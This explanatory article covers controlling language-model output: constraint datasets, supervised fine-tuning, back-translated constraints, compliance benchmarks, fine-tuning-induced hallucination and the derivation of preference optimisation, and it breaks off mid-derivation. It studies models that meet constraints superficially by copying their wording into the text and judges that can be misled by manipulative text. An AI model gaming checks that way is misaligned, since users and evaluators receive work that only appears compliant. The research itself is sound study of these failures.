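# Controlling what language models write: synthetic examples, preference data and controlled decoding

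## What does it mean to control a language model's output?

Controllable text generation is the study of how to make a language model's writing meet requirements set in advance. A requirement may concern form (valid JSON, at most 200 words), manner (polite, neutral, in French) or content (no insults, no facts beyond the ones supplied). People set such requirements whenever they ask a chatbot for "three sentences, no jargon". Software depends on them even more, because a program that expects a JSON record will fail if the model begins with a greeting. *GAPO* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists legal drafting, medical records and workflow automation as areas where breaking a requirement matters most.

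Developers have three main ways to get a model to comply. They can train it on examples of compliant text, train it on comparisons or scores that favour compliance, or leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text.

### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, gives its Qwen3.5 models a vocabulary of about 248,000. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. This is the next-token distribution. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small choices:

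$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Nothing in the sampling procedure looks ahead. It picks the thirtieth word of a product description without checking that the remaining twenty have room for the facts still missing, and a good deal of the trouble with constraints starts there.

The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn a text into a next-token distribution. They are set by training, most of which is pre-training, where the model learns to predict enormous quantities of ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a dataset meant to teach short answers can also change how it writes poems.

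Developers therefore want to know how far training has moved a model, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $P$ puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under $Q$. Suppose a model, midway through describing a kettle, gives "light" and "sturdy" a probability of 0.5 each, and after fine-tuning gives "sturdy" 0.9 and "light" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

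The quantity often appears as a penalty. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, give the standard form:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho).$$

Here $r$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training (the reference model), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\rho$. The penalty is meant to protect fluency, because without it the model may learn to write text that scores well but reads badly.

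### A task and its constraints

Gu and colleagues split a prompt $P=(T,C)$ into a free-text task $T$ and a set of constraints $C=\{C_1,\dots,C_n\}$. The function $L(R,C_i)$ equals 1 if the response $R$ satisfies constraint $C_i$ and 0 if it does not. They want a model whose responses satisfy all the constraints, which they express as maximising the expected value of $\sum_i L(R,C_i)$.

Taken literally, the sum is more lenient than the aim of meeting every constraint, since a response that meets four constraints out of five still earns four points. The product of the $L$ values matches that aim because it is zero if any constraint fails. For example, a model that independently meets each of three constraints 90% of the time satisfies 2.7 of them on average, but a user who needs all three will get them in only 73% of responses.

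The example used throughout is the task of describing an electric kettle for an online shop from five facts. The kettle holds 1.7 litres, is made of stainless steel, draws 2,200 watts, switches itself off and has a two-year guarantee. The description must be about 50 words long, use every fact and add no others. The two constraints on facts come from a dataset by Gu and colleagues, which covers 201 product categories and 93,616 property-value pairs. The length limit, added here, makes the task harder because the five facts fill perhaps 25 words, and a model may invent a detail, such as a cool-touch handle, to fill the rest.

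In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) require text to be fluent, helpful and diverse as well as to meet its constraints. Their example of failure is the gardening tip "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which stays on topic but is ungrammatical. They also point out that many constraints are unstated. A customer-service model should not insult the customer even if no prompt forbids it, so the set $C$ usually includes constraints that nobody typed.

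### Hard and soft constraints

The length limit on the kettle description is a hard constraint, meaning one that a program can check exactly, once somebody has decided that "about 50" means 45 to 55. The rule against adding facts is a soft constraint, meaning one that takes judgement to check. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "perfect for a busy kitchen" states a fact about the kettle or is only sales talk.

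"Use every fact" is a soft constraint, although it looks like a hard one. A program can search for the string "1.7 litres", but it will fail a description that says "1,700 ml" and pass one that says "unlike kettles that hold 1.7 litres". Many real constraints are like this, in that a program can check the clear cases but a reader has to judge the others.

Liang and colleagues use the two terms a little differently. They define hard control as control over a text's specific form, such as its structure, length, and required or forbidden words, and soft control as control over abstract attributes such as sentiment, style, topic and safety. The two usages mostly agree because programs check form well. Zhang and colleagues instead sort constraints into semantic, structural and lexical ones. Sorting them by whether a program can check them is more useful here, because that determines who or what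 can supply the training signal. A program can check the length of a million responses overnight, but judging tone requires people or another model.

### Three families of control

Gu and colleagues use "data-level control" to mean choosing training data that teaches a model to respond within specified boundaries. They distinguish two methods.

One method is to synthesise instruction–response pairs that satisfy the constraints and train the model to imitate them. For the kettle, developers would collect thousands of product sheets, write a compliant description for each (usually with the help of another model) and use supervised fine-tuning to make those descriptions more probable. The other method uses preference data, in which each item contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. If one response is a faithful description and the other mentions the imaginary handle,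 training makes the faithful one more likely relative to the other. Many systems replace the labelled pair with a score, which may come from a reward model (a model trained to grade responses) or a verifier (a program or model that checks whether a response complies).

Gu and colleagues argue that neither method teaches a model to understand a constraint. They give this as the reason for their own method, which varies the constraints in the prompt and keeps the response fixed. Their claim about understanding has to be tested empirically, but there is reason to worry, because training data never isolates a constraint perfectly. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sentiment dataset whose positive texts tend to be about science and whose negative texts tend to be about finance. The model may learn to associate the topics with the sentiments, and then write badly when someone asks for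 positive text about finance.

Decoding-time control leaves the model's weights unchanged. It intervenes after the model computes the next-token distribution and before a token is chosen. To keep the kettle description within its word limits, a program could block the end-of-response token until the forty-fifth word and force it at the fifty-fifth. To guarantee JSON, it could block every token that JSON's grammar forbids at that point, a technique called constrained decoding. For a polite tone, it could use a classifier to score candidate continuations and shift probability towards the polite ones.

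Strictly, controlled decoding is not data-level control, because it doesn't use training examples to change the language model. The model's old behaviour returns as soon as the controller is switched off, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its new behaviour. The distinction is somewhat blurred, though, because the classifiers and reward models that steer decoding are generally trained on labelled or preference data, often the same data that could have trained the language model directly.

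### Older ways of dividing the field, and the place of prompting

The two surveys classify control methods differently. Liang and colleagues divide them by when the intervention happens. Training-stage methods are retraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inference-stage methods, applied when the finished model is in use, are prompting, decoding-time intervention and manipulation of the model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues use three groups: fine-tuning, retraining or rebuilding the model, and post-processing during decoding.

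| Approach | What it changes | Liang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | Weights | Training stage, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Comparisons or scores | Weights | Training stage, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
| Decoding-time control | Choice of tokens | Inference stage | Post-processing |
| Prompting | Input text | Inference stage | Fine-tuning |

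The distinction between training and inference is clear, and it matches the one between data-level and decoding-time control. But it groups together imitating good examples and learning from comparisons. It makes sense to separate these two, since they need different data and may fail in different ways. Retraining from scratch is also data-level control. For instance, the early model CTRL was trained on 140 gigabytes of text in which each passage began with a label for its domain or style, so a user could later request a style by typing its label. Retraining from scratch is now rare for large models because it is expensive.

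Zhang and colleagues classify prompting as fine-tuning, and Liang and colleagues object. Much of the disagreement arises because "prompting" refers to two things. Zhang and colleagues meant prefix tuning, in which an algorithm learns a short string of numbers to place before the input. This is training, even though the model's weights stay frozen. The word also covers typed instructions such as "use about 50 words", which involve no training. Zaib and Alhazmi (2026), in *From Instruction to Output*, call prompting an input-level control that complements fine-tuning and decoding. They judge that it needs fewer resources and is more adaptable than fine-tuning, but is less consistent. They also find that it works less well when a prompt sets several attributes of style at once, because the output tends to favour one at the expense of the others.

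In the notation above, $C$ appears in the prompt. Even a fine-tuned model needs the prompt to specify whether the limit is 50 or 80 words. Prompting therefore works better as the baseline than as a fourth family of methods. Any other method can be measured by how much it improves compliance over a clear request alone.

### Measuring compliance

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy the constraint. The most widely used test for hard constraints is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It covers 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, including word counts, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, JSON output, all lower case and no commas. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard for success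 is unclear. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more verifiable instructions. The researchers used a model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the prompts for variety, then edited the results by hand.

Even an exact check can reject a response that follows the instruction. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting symbols make a simple string match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose score accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes. These are the original and seven variants made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. This allows for an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept an essay that exceeds its word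 limit only because of its first line. Each score is reported both as the share of single instructions followed and as the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, which is the product described earlier. On the strict check, GPT-4 in late 2023 scored 83.57% by instruction and 76.89% by prompt. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07%.

Newer models have passed those scores. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5, from early 2026, lists 94.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 93.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 92.6 for the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 90.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By November 2026, the top score on LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which tracks 151 models, was 96.8, and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 96.7. The Indian developer Sarvam reported 96.5 on the strict, every-instruction measure, on which GPT-4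 had scored 76.89.

Small differences between scores this high mean little, partly because published scores are not all calculated the same way. Some developers report the loose score, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. Scores near the maximum also don't show that the problem is solved, since the same four models score between 58.0 and 76.5 on IFBench, a later test of precise instructions from the research institute Ai2.

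A compliance rate can also overstate control by counting constraints that the model would have met anyway. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and the sample answer gives only a name, a place and a year. *Harness-IF* (2026) measured this effect for coding agents, with 12 leading models and about 40,000 verdicts on single rules. All 12 had lower compliance rates on rules that went against their default habits than they did overall, and the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 7.3 points. A fair estimate of control would subtract the rate at which a model satisfies the constraint without being asked.

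Soft constraints need a different kind of verifier. For tone, topic or toxicity, the usual choice is a classifier, a model trained on labelled texts to recognise the attribute, since controlling an attribute is, according to Zhang and colleagues, the reverse of recognising it. For more specific constraints, such as "add no facts" in the kettle example, evaluators use human readers or a large model as a judge. Some benchmarks give the judge a checklist of specific questions instead of asking for one overall grade; *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) cites CFBench, a Chinese benchmark, as an example. Zaib and Alhazmi report that strong judges correlate well with human experts, but warn that they can be biased, can be misled by text written to manipulate them, and can end up grading models from their own family.

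The choice of verifier can change a model's score substantially. In their product-description experiments, Gu and colleagues had several evaluators grade the output of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, before any extra training. GPT-4o as judge gave it 75.4, two specially trained reward models gave it 61.4 and 52.3, and human evaluators gave it 45. The scales may not line up exactly, but with a 30-point spread, a compliance rate for a soft constraint means little unless we know which evaluator produced it.

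## How can written examples teach a model to obey a constraint?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ of $T$ tokens, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each term is the cost of one token. If the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. A response that the model would almost certainly have written anyway costs very little, so it teaches very little.

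The constraint has no term of its own in this sum and enters only as part of the prompt. Suppose an example description of the kettle contains the words "holds 1.7 litres in a sturdy body". A model that favours "1.8" over "1.7" is penalised for one badly predicted token, and so is a model that favours "solid" over "sturdy", although only the first error breaks a constraint. Meeting the length limit depends heavily on the end-of-response token, which is one token among perhaps seventy.

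The main limitation of SFT is that it shows the model only good responses and gives no explicit feedback on worse ones, as Jiang (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of "sturdy" lowers the total probability of the alternatives at that position. But the example doesn't show which alternatives violate the constraint and which would finish the sentence equally well.

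A model can also reach a low loss without learning to obey the constraint. If every example in the dataset is about 50 words long, the model can always write 50 words and ignore the number in the prompt. Using the number helps lower the loss only when some prompts ask for 50 words and others for 80, with responses to match. Much of the work on SFT for constraints has therefore gone into making data with enough variety.

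### From control codes to evolved instructions

CTRL, which Salesforce released in 2019, learned from varied internet text. The labels on its training passages, known as control codes, usually came from information already attached to the text, such as the website or a review's star rating, so no one had to annotate anything. The set of codes was fixed, so users could request only what a code covered, such as a five-star review.

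InstructCTG, a method from 2023, lets users state constraints in ordinary language instead of codes. It uses standard language-analysis tools and simple rules to find constraints that existing passages already meet, such as their length or the words they contain. It then writes those constraints as instructions and fine-tunes a model to produce each passage in reply.

Both methods started from text that people had written. Self-Instruct (2022) had a language model write the data. It starts with a small pool of example tasks, shows a few of them to the model, asks for more in the same format, and filters the results. WizardLM (2023) used a procedure called Evol-Instruct, in which a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to make it more complex. One of its rewriting prompts is for adding a constraint, so "describe this kettle" might become "describe this kettle in under 60 words". Jiang notes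 that the variety of the starting tasks often still limits the variety of the output in such methods.

### Adding constraints to an instruction

The usual recipe today builds on these ideas. For the kettle it would go like this:

1. Take a seed instruction, "Describe this kettle for an online shop", together with the five facts.
2. Add constraints from a list of templates or from a model's suggestions: about 50 words, every fact, no other facts.
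3. Have a strong model, the teacher, write a response to the full prompt.
4. Check the response. A script counts the words, and a judge model compares the text with the fact sheet.
5. Discard failures and near-duplicates, and train on what is left.

Suppose the teacher's first attempt is 61 words long, and the script rejects it. The second has 52 words but invents a cool-touch handle, so the judge should reject it. The third passes and enters the dataset. The quality of these checks limits what the student model can learn, because if the judge misses the handle, the loss will reward the student for inventing one.

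Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) object in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* that this approach relies on the teacher's ability to follow complicated instructions, which even the best models of the time lacked. The objection is somewhat weaker now that IFEval scores have risen. But the leading models still fail many of the less familiar constraints in IFBench, and a teacher must already be able to meet unusual constraints to produce a dataset that teaches them.

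In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much the prompts themselves matter. Self-Instruct asks a model to write a new prompt straight away, but Yu and colleagues had the model first study two seed prompts, work out what made them good, and plan a new one of similar difficulty. For questions with a checkable answer, the model also wrote the answer. They then had the model solve each of these questions several times from scratch, and dropped the question if the most common answer disagreed with the original one.

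The researchers used the results to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Its average accuracy was 42.7% after training on 5,000 Self-Instruct questions and 53.0% after training on 5,000 questions from the new method. Filtering the new questions down to 2,926 raised accuracy to 57.2%. Some of the improvement came from letting the model reason before answering. Doing this with the Self-Instruct questions raised accuracy to 49.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain before filtering.

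Open-ended prompts have no answer to check, so Yu and colleagues filtered them differently. They generated 32 prompts from each pair of seeds, sampled several responses to each prompt, scored the responses with a reward model, and kept the prompt whose worst response scored highest. This makes sense because a muddled prompt will probably produce at least one bad response. On two tests of general helpfulness, the average win rate was 47.4 with Self-Instruct prompts and 53.9 with planned ones. Filtering added only 0.8 for planned prompts, but 3.9 for prompts written by real users, which are noisier.

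This is decent evidence that planning and filtering improve prompts, but only indirect evidence about SFT on constraints, because Yu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, and their tests didn't measure compliance. Filtering may well matter more in SFT, where the model copies whatever response is in the dataset.

### Reading constraints off a finished response

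Constraint back-translation runs the recipe the other way. It starts with an instruction and a response that already exist, finds constraints that the response happens to satisfy, and adds those to the instruction. (The name comes from machine translation, where researchers translate existing text backwards to create training pairs.) Suppose a shop already has this description:

> This 1.7-litre stainless steel kettle boils enough water for the whole family. Its 2,200-watt element works fast, and the kettle switches itself off once the water boils. It lifts off its base, pours without dripping and comes with a two-year guarantee.

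A script counts 48 words in an existing response and writes the constraint "use between 40 and 60 words". A model reads the same response and proposes "address the reader directly", "mention the guarantee last" and "say that the kettle pours without dripping". The response already meets all four constraints, so nobody has to write a new response or discard any.

Back-translation can produce only constraints that an existing text already satisfies. It can't pair this description with "Add no facts beyond the five supplied", because the description mentions dripping, which was not on the fact sheet. To teach that constraint, a developer would have to reconstruct the fact sheet from the description as well, so that it includes the drip-free spout.

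Qi and colleagues applied the method to 4,500 instruction–response pairs from four public datasets, keeping only responses of more than 300 words because longer texts satisfy more constraints. Scripts handled six types of constraint, including length, keywords and punctuation. Llama 3 70B proposed the rest and then checked whether the response met them. The researchers combined six to eight constraints at a time to produce CRAB, a dataset of 13,500 examples.

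They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on CRAB mixed with ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This raised its average IFEval score from 25.2 to 54.5. Conifer, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the constraints before the responses, had brought the same base model to 53.9. On FollowBench, which stacks up to five constraints on one instruction, Conifer did slightly better, with 44.9 against 43.3. The two methods therefore performed about equally after SFT alone, and the case for back-translation rests more on cost and prose quality. In a separate check on 100 instructions, GPT-4o gave full marks for engagement, clarity, fluency and coherence less often to responses Llama wrote under constraints than to those it wrote freely.

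Back-translation did clearly worse on style. Few texts in ordinary datasets read like Shakespeare, so a script or model can rarely derive the instruction "write in the style of Shakespeare" from them. A teacher model can follow such an instruction if it is given before the model writes. Qi and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

### The copy-and-paste shortcut

Another problem with the constraint about dripping is that it was taken from the answer, so a model can satisfy it by copying its words. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studies this shortcut in news articles, stories and blog posts. One of the articles reports on student protests in Alaska and names the association that organised them. The model that writes the constraints copies that name into a constraint, so the model under test only has to repeat it.

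Such constraints are unnatural, because people who ask for an article rarely know its details in advance. They also make a test too easy, because the 39 that Sharma and colleagues use per article reveal much of the original. And a model trained on them may learn to copy constraints into its text instead of writing a text that fulfils them. In an extreme case, it could meet the demand for a happy ending by closing a story with the words "this story has a happy ending".

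To fix this, Sharma and colleagues take a second article on a similar subject and ask for constraints that both articles satisfy. The constraint in the example then no longer names the Alaskan association and only requires a description of how student or community groups organised the protest. Constraints this general can be too easy, so the researchers also have a model write articles from the task alone, without the constraints. For news, these articles met 53% of the two-article constraints by accident, and 23% of those from a single article. A model then writes harder constraints to replace only the ones that were met. This resembles the correction for unprompted compliance described earlier, but it happens before the test instead of after it.

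They also score differently. A judge checks each constraint twice, once against the full article of about 500 words and once against a summary a quarter as long. A constraint that the article satisfies only in a passing detail should disappear in the summary. Here are the percentages of constraints satisfied for news:

| Source of constraints | Easy ones hardened | GPT-5 Mini, article | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama-3 8B, article | Llama-3 8B, summary |
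|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | No | 89.7 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 15.2 |
| One article | Yes | 77.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 9.4 |
| Two articles | No | 95.1 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 27.7 |
| Two articles | Yes | 78.2 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 10.6 |

GPT-5 Mini's compliance falls from 90% to 78% under the full method, and the table shows that the hardening causes the drop. Using two articles on its own makes the constraints easier, and it makes no real difference to the article score once the easy constraints are removed. It does raise GPT-5 Mini's summary score from 35.5 to 46.5, but Llama-3 8B, a much weaker model, gains almost nothing.

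The constraints also became more natural. Two experts compared them with constraints that crowd workers had written for the same tasks. When the machine had worked from one article, the experts preferred its constraints 36% of the time and the human ones 59%. With the full method, they preferred the machine's constraints 48% of the time and the human ones 41%. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of comparisons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

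Copying is harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues compared each constraint with the most similar sentence in the reference article, and average similarity fell from 0.546 to 0.489. Similarity between the constraints and the new articles fell less for GPT-5 Mini, from 0.589 to 0.561, and didn't fall for Llama-3 8B. The researchers consider the summary score more reliable because a model can copy a constraint in other words.

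The summary score is hard to interpret because 39 constraints may not fit into 125 words. As a check, reported in the appendix, the models also wrote 125-word articles directly. With hardened constraints from single news articles, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 78.8% in its full articles, 29.3% in the summaries and 37.1% in the short articles, so length alone explains most of the drop from full articles to summaries. Llama-3 8B satisfied 31.2%, 6.5% and 21.2%, so length explains less than half of its drop. The evidence for superficial compliance is therefore good for Llama-3 8B but fairly thin for GPT-5 Mini, the stronger model.

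Sharma and colleagues tested nine models, and the two scores ranked some of them differently. In news, with constraints from two articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 Mini 85.2 to 78.5 on full articles but lost 22.7 to 36.1 on summaries. These are averages over two judges who disagreed a good deal about summaries, with one giving Sonnet 31.2 and the other 14.2.

No one has yet shown that back-translated data teaches the shortcut. Sharma and colleagues tested only models that were already trained, and they offer the idea only as a possible explanation for the superficial compliance they observed. The explanation is plausible for datasets like CRAB, whose scripts pick keyword constraints directly from the response. Testing it would take two training runs that differ only in whether the constraints are specific or general.

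### Does imitation teach the constraint, or only its examples?

If Gu and colleagues are right that imitation doesn't teach a model to understand a constraint, the model should fail when the constraint appears in a setting its training examples didn't cover.

In *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three standard datasets, one each for sentiment, topic and toxicity, and then asked for all three attributes at once. The model got the sentiment right in 99% of outputs, but the topic in only 42% and the toxicity in 51%. It got all three right in 22%. The sentiment examples were all film reviews, and the negative ones included sarcasm and other toxic language, so the data didn't separate negative sentiment from toxicity, or sentiment from the topic of film.

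Changing the data helped a great deal. GPT-3.5 labelled each text for the other two attributes, wrote more specific labels ("disappointed" instead of "negative"), and rewrote texts from one dataset to carry an attribute from another. The researchers let it skip difficult cases, asked for each label three times, and kept only consistent labels. They also discarded the rewrites closest to the original, since GPT-3.5 had often just copied its input. The model trained on the augmented data got all three attributes right in 48% of outputs. This gain doesn't come from having more examples, because the researchers used general instruction data to keep the two training sets the same size. Leaving out the rewritten texts cut the success rate to 30%, the largest loss from removing any one ingredient.

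Much of the apparent failure to understand constraints, though not all of it, came from examples that didn't vary the constraints independently. More than half of the outputs still missed at least one attribute, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 99% to 78%.

Qi and colleagues tried a more direct approach called reverse training. Their model learns both to write a response that meets given constraints and to state the constraints when given a prompt and response. This exercise should help if imitation alone doesn't teach what a constraint means. It helped slightly on IFEval, where removing it lowered the score from 54.5 to 52.1, but removing it also raised the score on FollowBench's harder levels from 32.8 to 33.5.

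Surprisingly, removing the ordinary exercise did even less harm. A model trained to name CRAB's constraints but not to write its responses still scored 53.9 on IFEval. Learning to name constraints may help a model obey them, or much of the improvement may have come from the ShareGPT conversations that every version also trained on. No model in the comparison was trained on ShareGPT alone, so we can't separate the two explanations.

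### Does imitation encourage fabrication?

The other criticism of SFT is that it teaches models to make things up. *PRISM* (2026) summarises the concern that imitation can push a model towards confidently reproducing answers that go beyond what it reliably knows. For example, the teacher might recognise the kettle's brand and add that the model won a design award. If the student has never come across the award, it may learn only that product descriptions mention awards, and invent one when it next describes a toaster.

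In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained models on factual questions and varied the share of examples whose answers the models didn't already know. The models learned those examples much more slowly than the rest, and as they learned them, their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment to find the cause. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, and tracked its accuracy on other questions it had answered correctly before. Accuracy first rose to 93% as the model got used to the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about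 96%, so imitation alone did not cause the drop.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones because the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-sounding things. They taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes. The model's score on real places fell by as much as 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most 4 with the codes. The more obvious explanation is that the model learns to bluff, because training rewards an answer to every question whether the model knows it or not. But both sets call for the same amount of bluffing, so bluffing alone would not explain the difference.

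That result is more limited than it seems, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Forgetting can't explain why a model invents a biography for someone it never learned about, and bluffing remains a reasonable explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that supports this explanation. When fine-tuned models are asked questions beyond their knowledge, their answers imitate the training examples that were also beyond it.

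In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence on this second kind of fabrication, using ordinary instruction data. They split each training response into single claims, tested the base model (the model before fine-tuning) on each one, and counted a claim as known if the model could recall it consistently. Then they built three versions of the dataset, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

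They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims declined 214 times, and 52% of the claims it did make were correct. With half the claims known, the model declined 13 times and got 40% right. With none known, it declined 4 times and got 39% right. All three had seen the same number of refusals in training, so the difference in willingness to refuse must come from the answers. Training on unknown claims seems to have taught the models to guess instead of declining. The half-known dataset did hardly better than the unknown one, which suggests that light filtering won't help much. However, the experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the responses in the all-known version contained somewhat more claims.

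Removing unknown claims has drawbacks. When Becker and colleagues did this to a standard dataset in their main comparison, the model declined so often that the number of correct statements in its biographies fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Its IFEval score also dropped from 57.5 to 54.3, entirely because it refused 30 prompts, mostly for creative writing. Training a model to be careful about facts can therefore make it fail constraints unrelated to facts.

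The fault that critics describe lies mainly in the examples, and can be reduced by changing them or by limiting how far training moves the model. When Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model close to an early snapshot of itself, the 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points and the model still learned the new facts. However, Becker and colleagues found that training on the base model's own answers did not improve accuracy, because those answers also contain fabrications.

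The kettle is an easier case than a biography because the prompt supplies all the facts the model needs. The important thing is that the example descriptions stick to their fact sheets. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Thulke and colleagues removed training examples that strayed from their source documents, and the resulting model kept closer to the documents it was given. A shop would do the same by deleting every training description that mentions an award, a handle or anything else missing from its fact sheet.

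## How do comparisons between responses change what a model writes?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning data, preference data pairs a good response with a worse one. For the kettle, a pair might hold two 52-word descriptions that differ in a single phrase, where the rejected one mentions a cool-touch handle that the kettle doesn't have. The label records which description is better, but not why or by how much.

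To turn such labels into something a model can maximise, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

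If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change these probabilities.

### One objective and two ways to reach it

The usual objective is the KL-penalised reward introduced earlier, averaged over the model's responses, with the reference model now written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

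$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is because the objective, written in terms of $\pi^*$, equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$.

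The solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes the faithful description 20% of the time and the one with the handle 80% of the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the faithful description rises to 40%. With $\beta=0.5$ it reaches 65%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it passes 99.9%. A response that the reference model would never write stays at zero probability, whatever its reward.

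Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. The older method approximates it with reinforcement learning. Developers first train a reward model on the pairs, minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. PPO limits the size of each update so that one batch of responses can't change the model too much. The procedure takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, because it involves several models and constant sampling.

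Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually known as DPO. They read the solution backwards, so that the language model's own probabilities reveal the reward:

1. Take logarithms of the solution: $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$.
2. Solve for the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
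3. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.
4. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The result is a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling during training:

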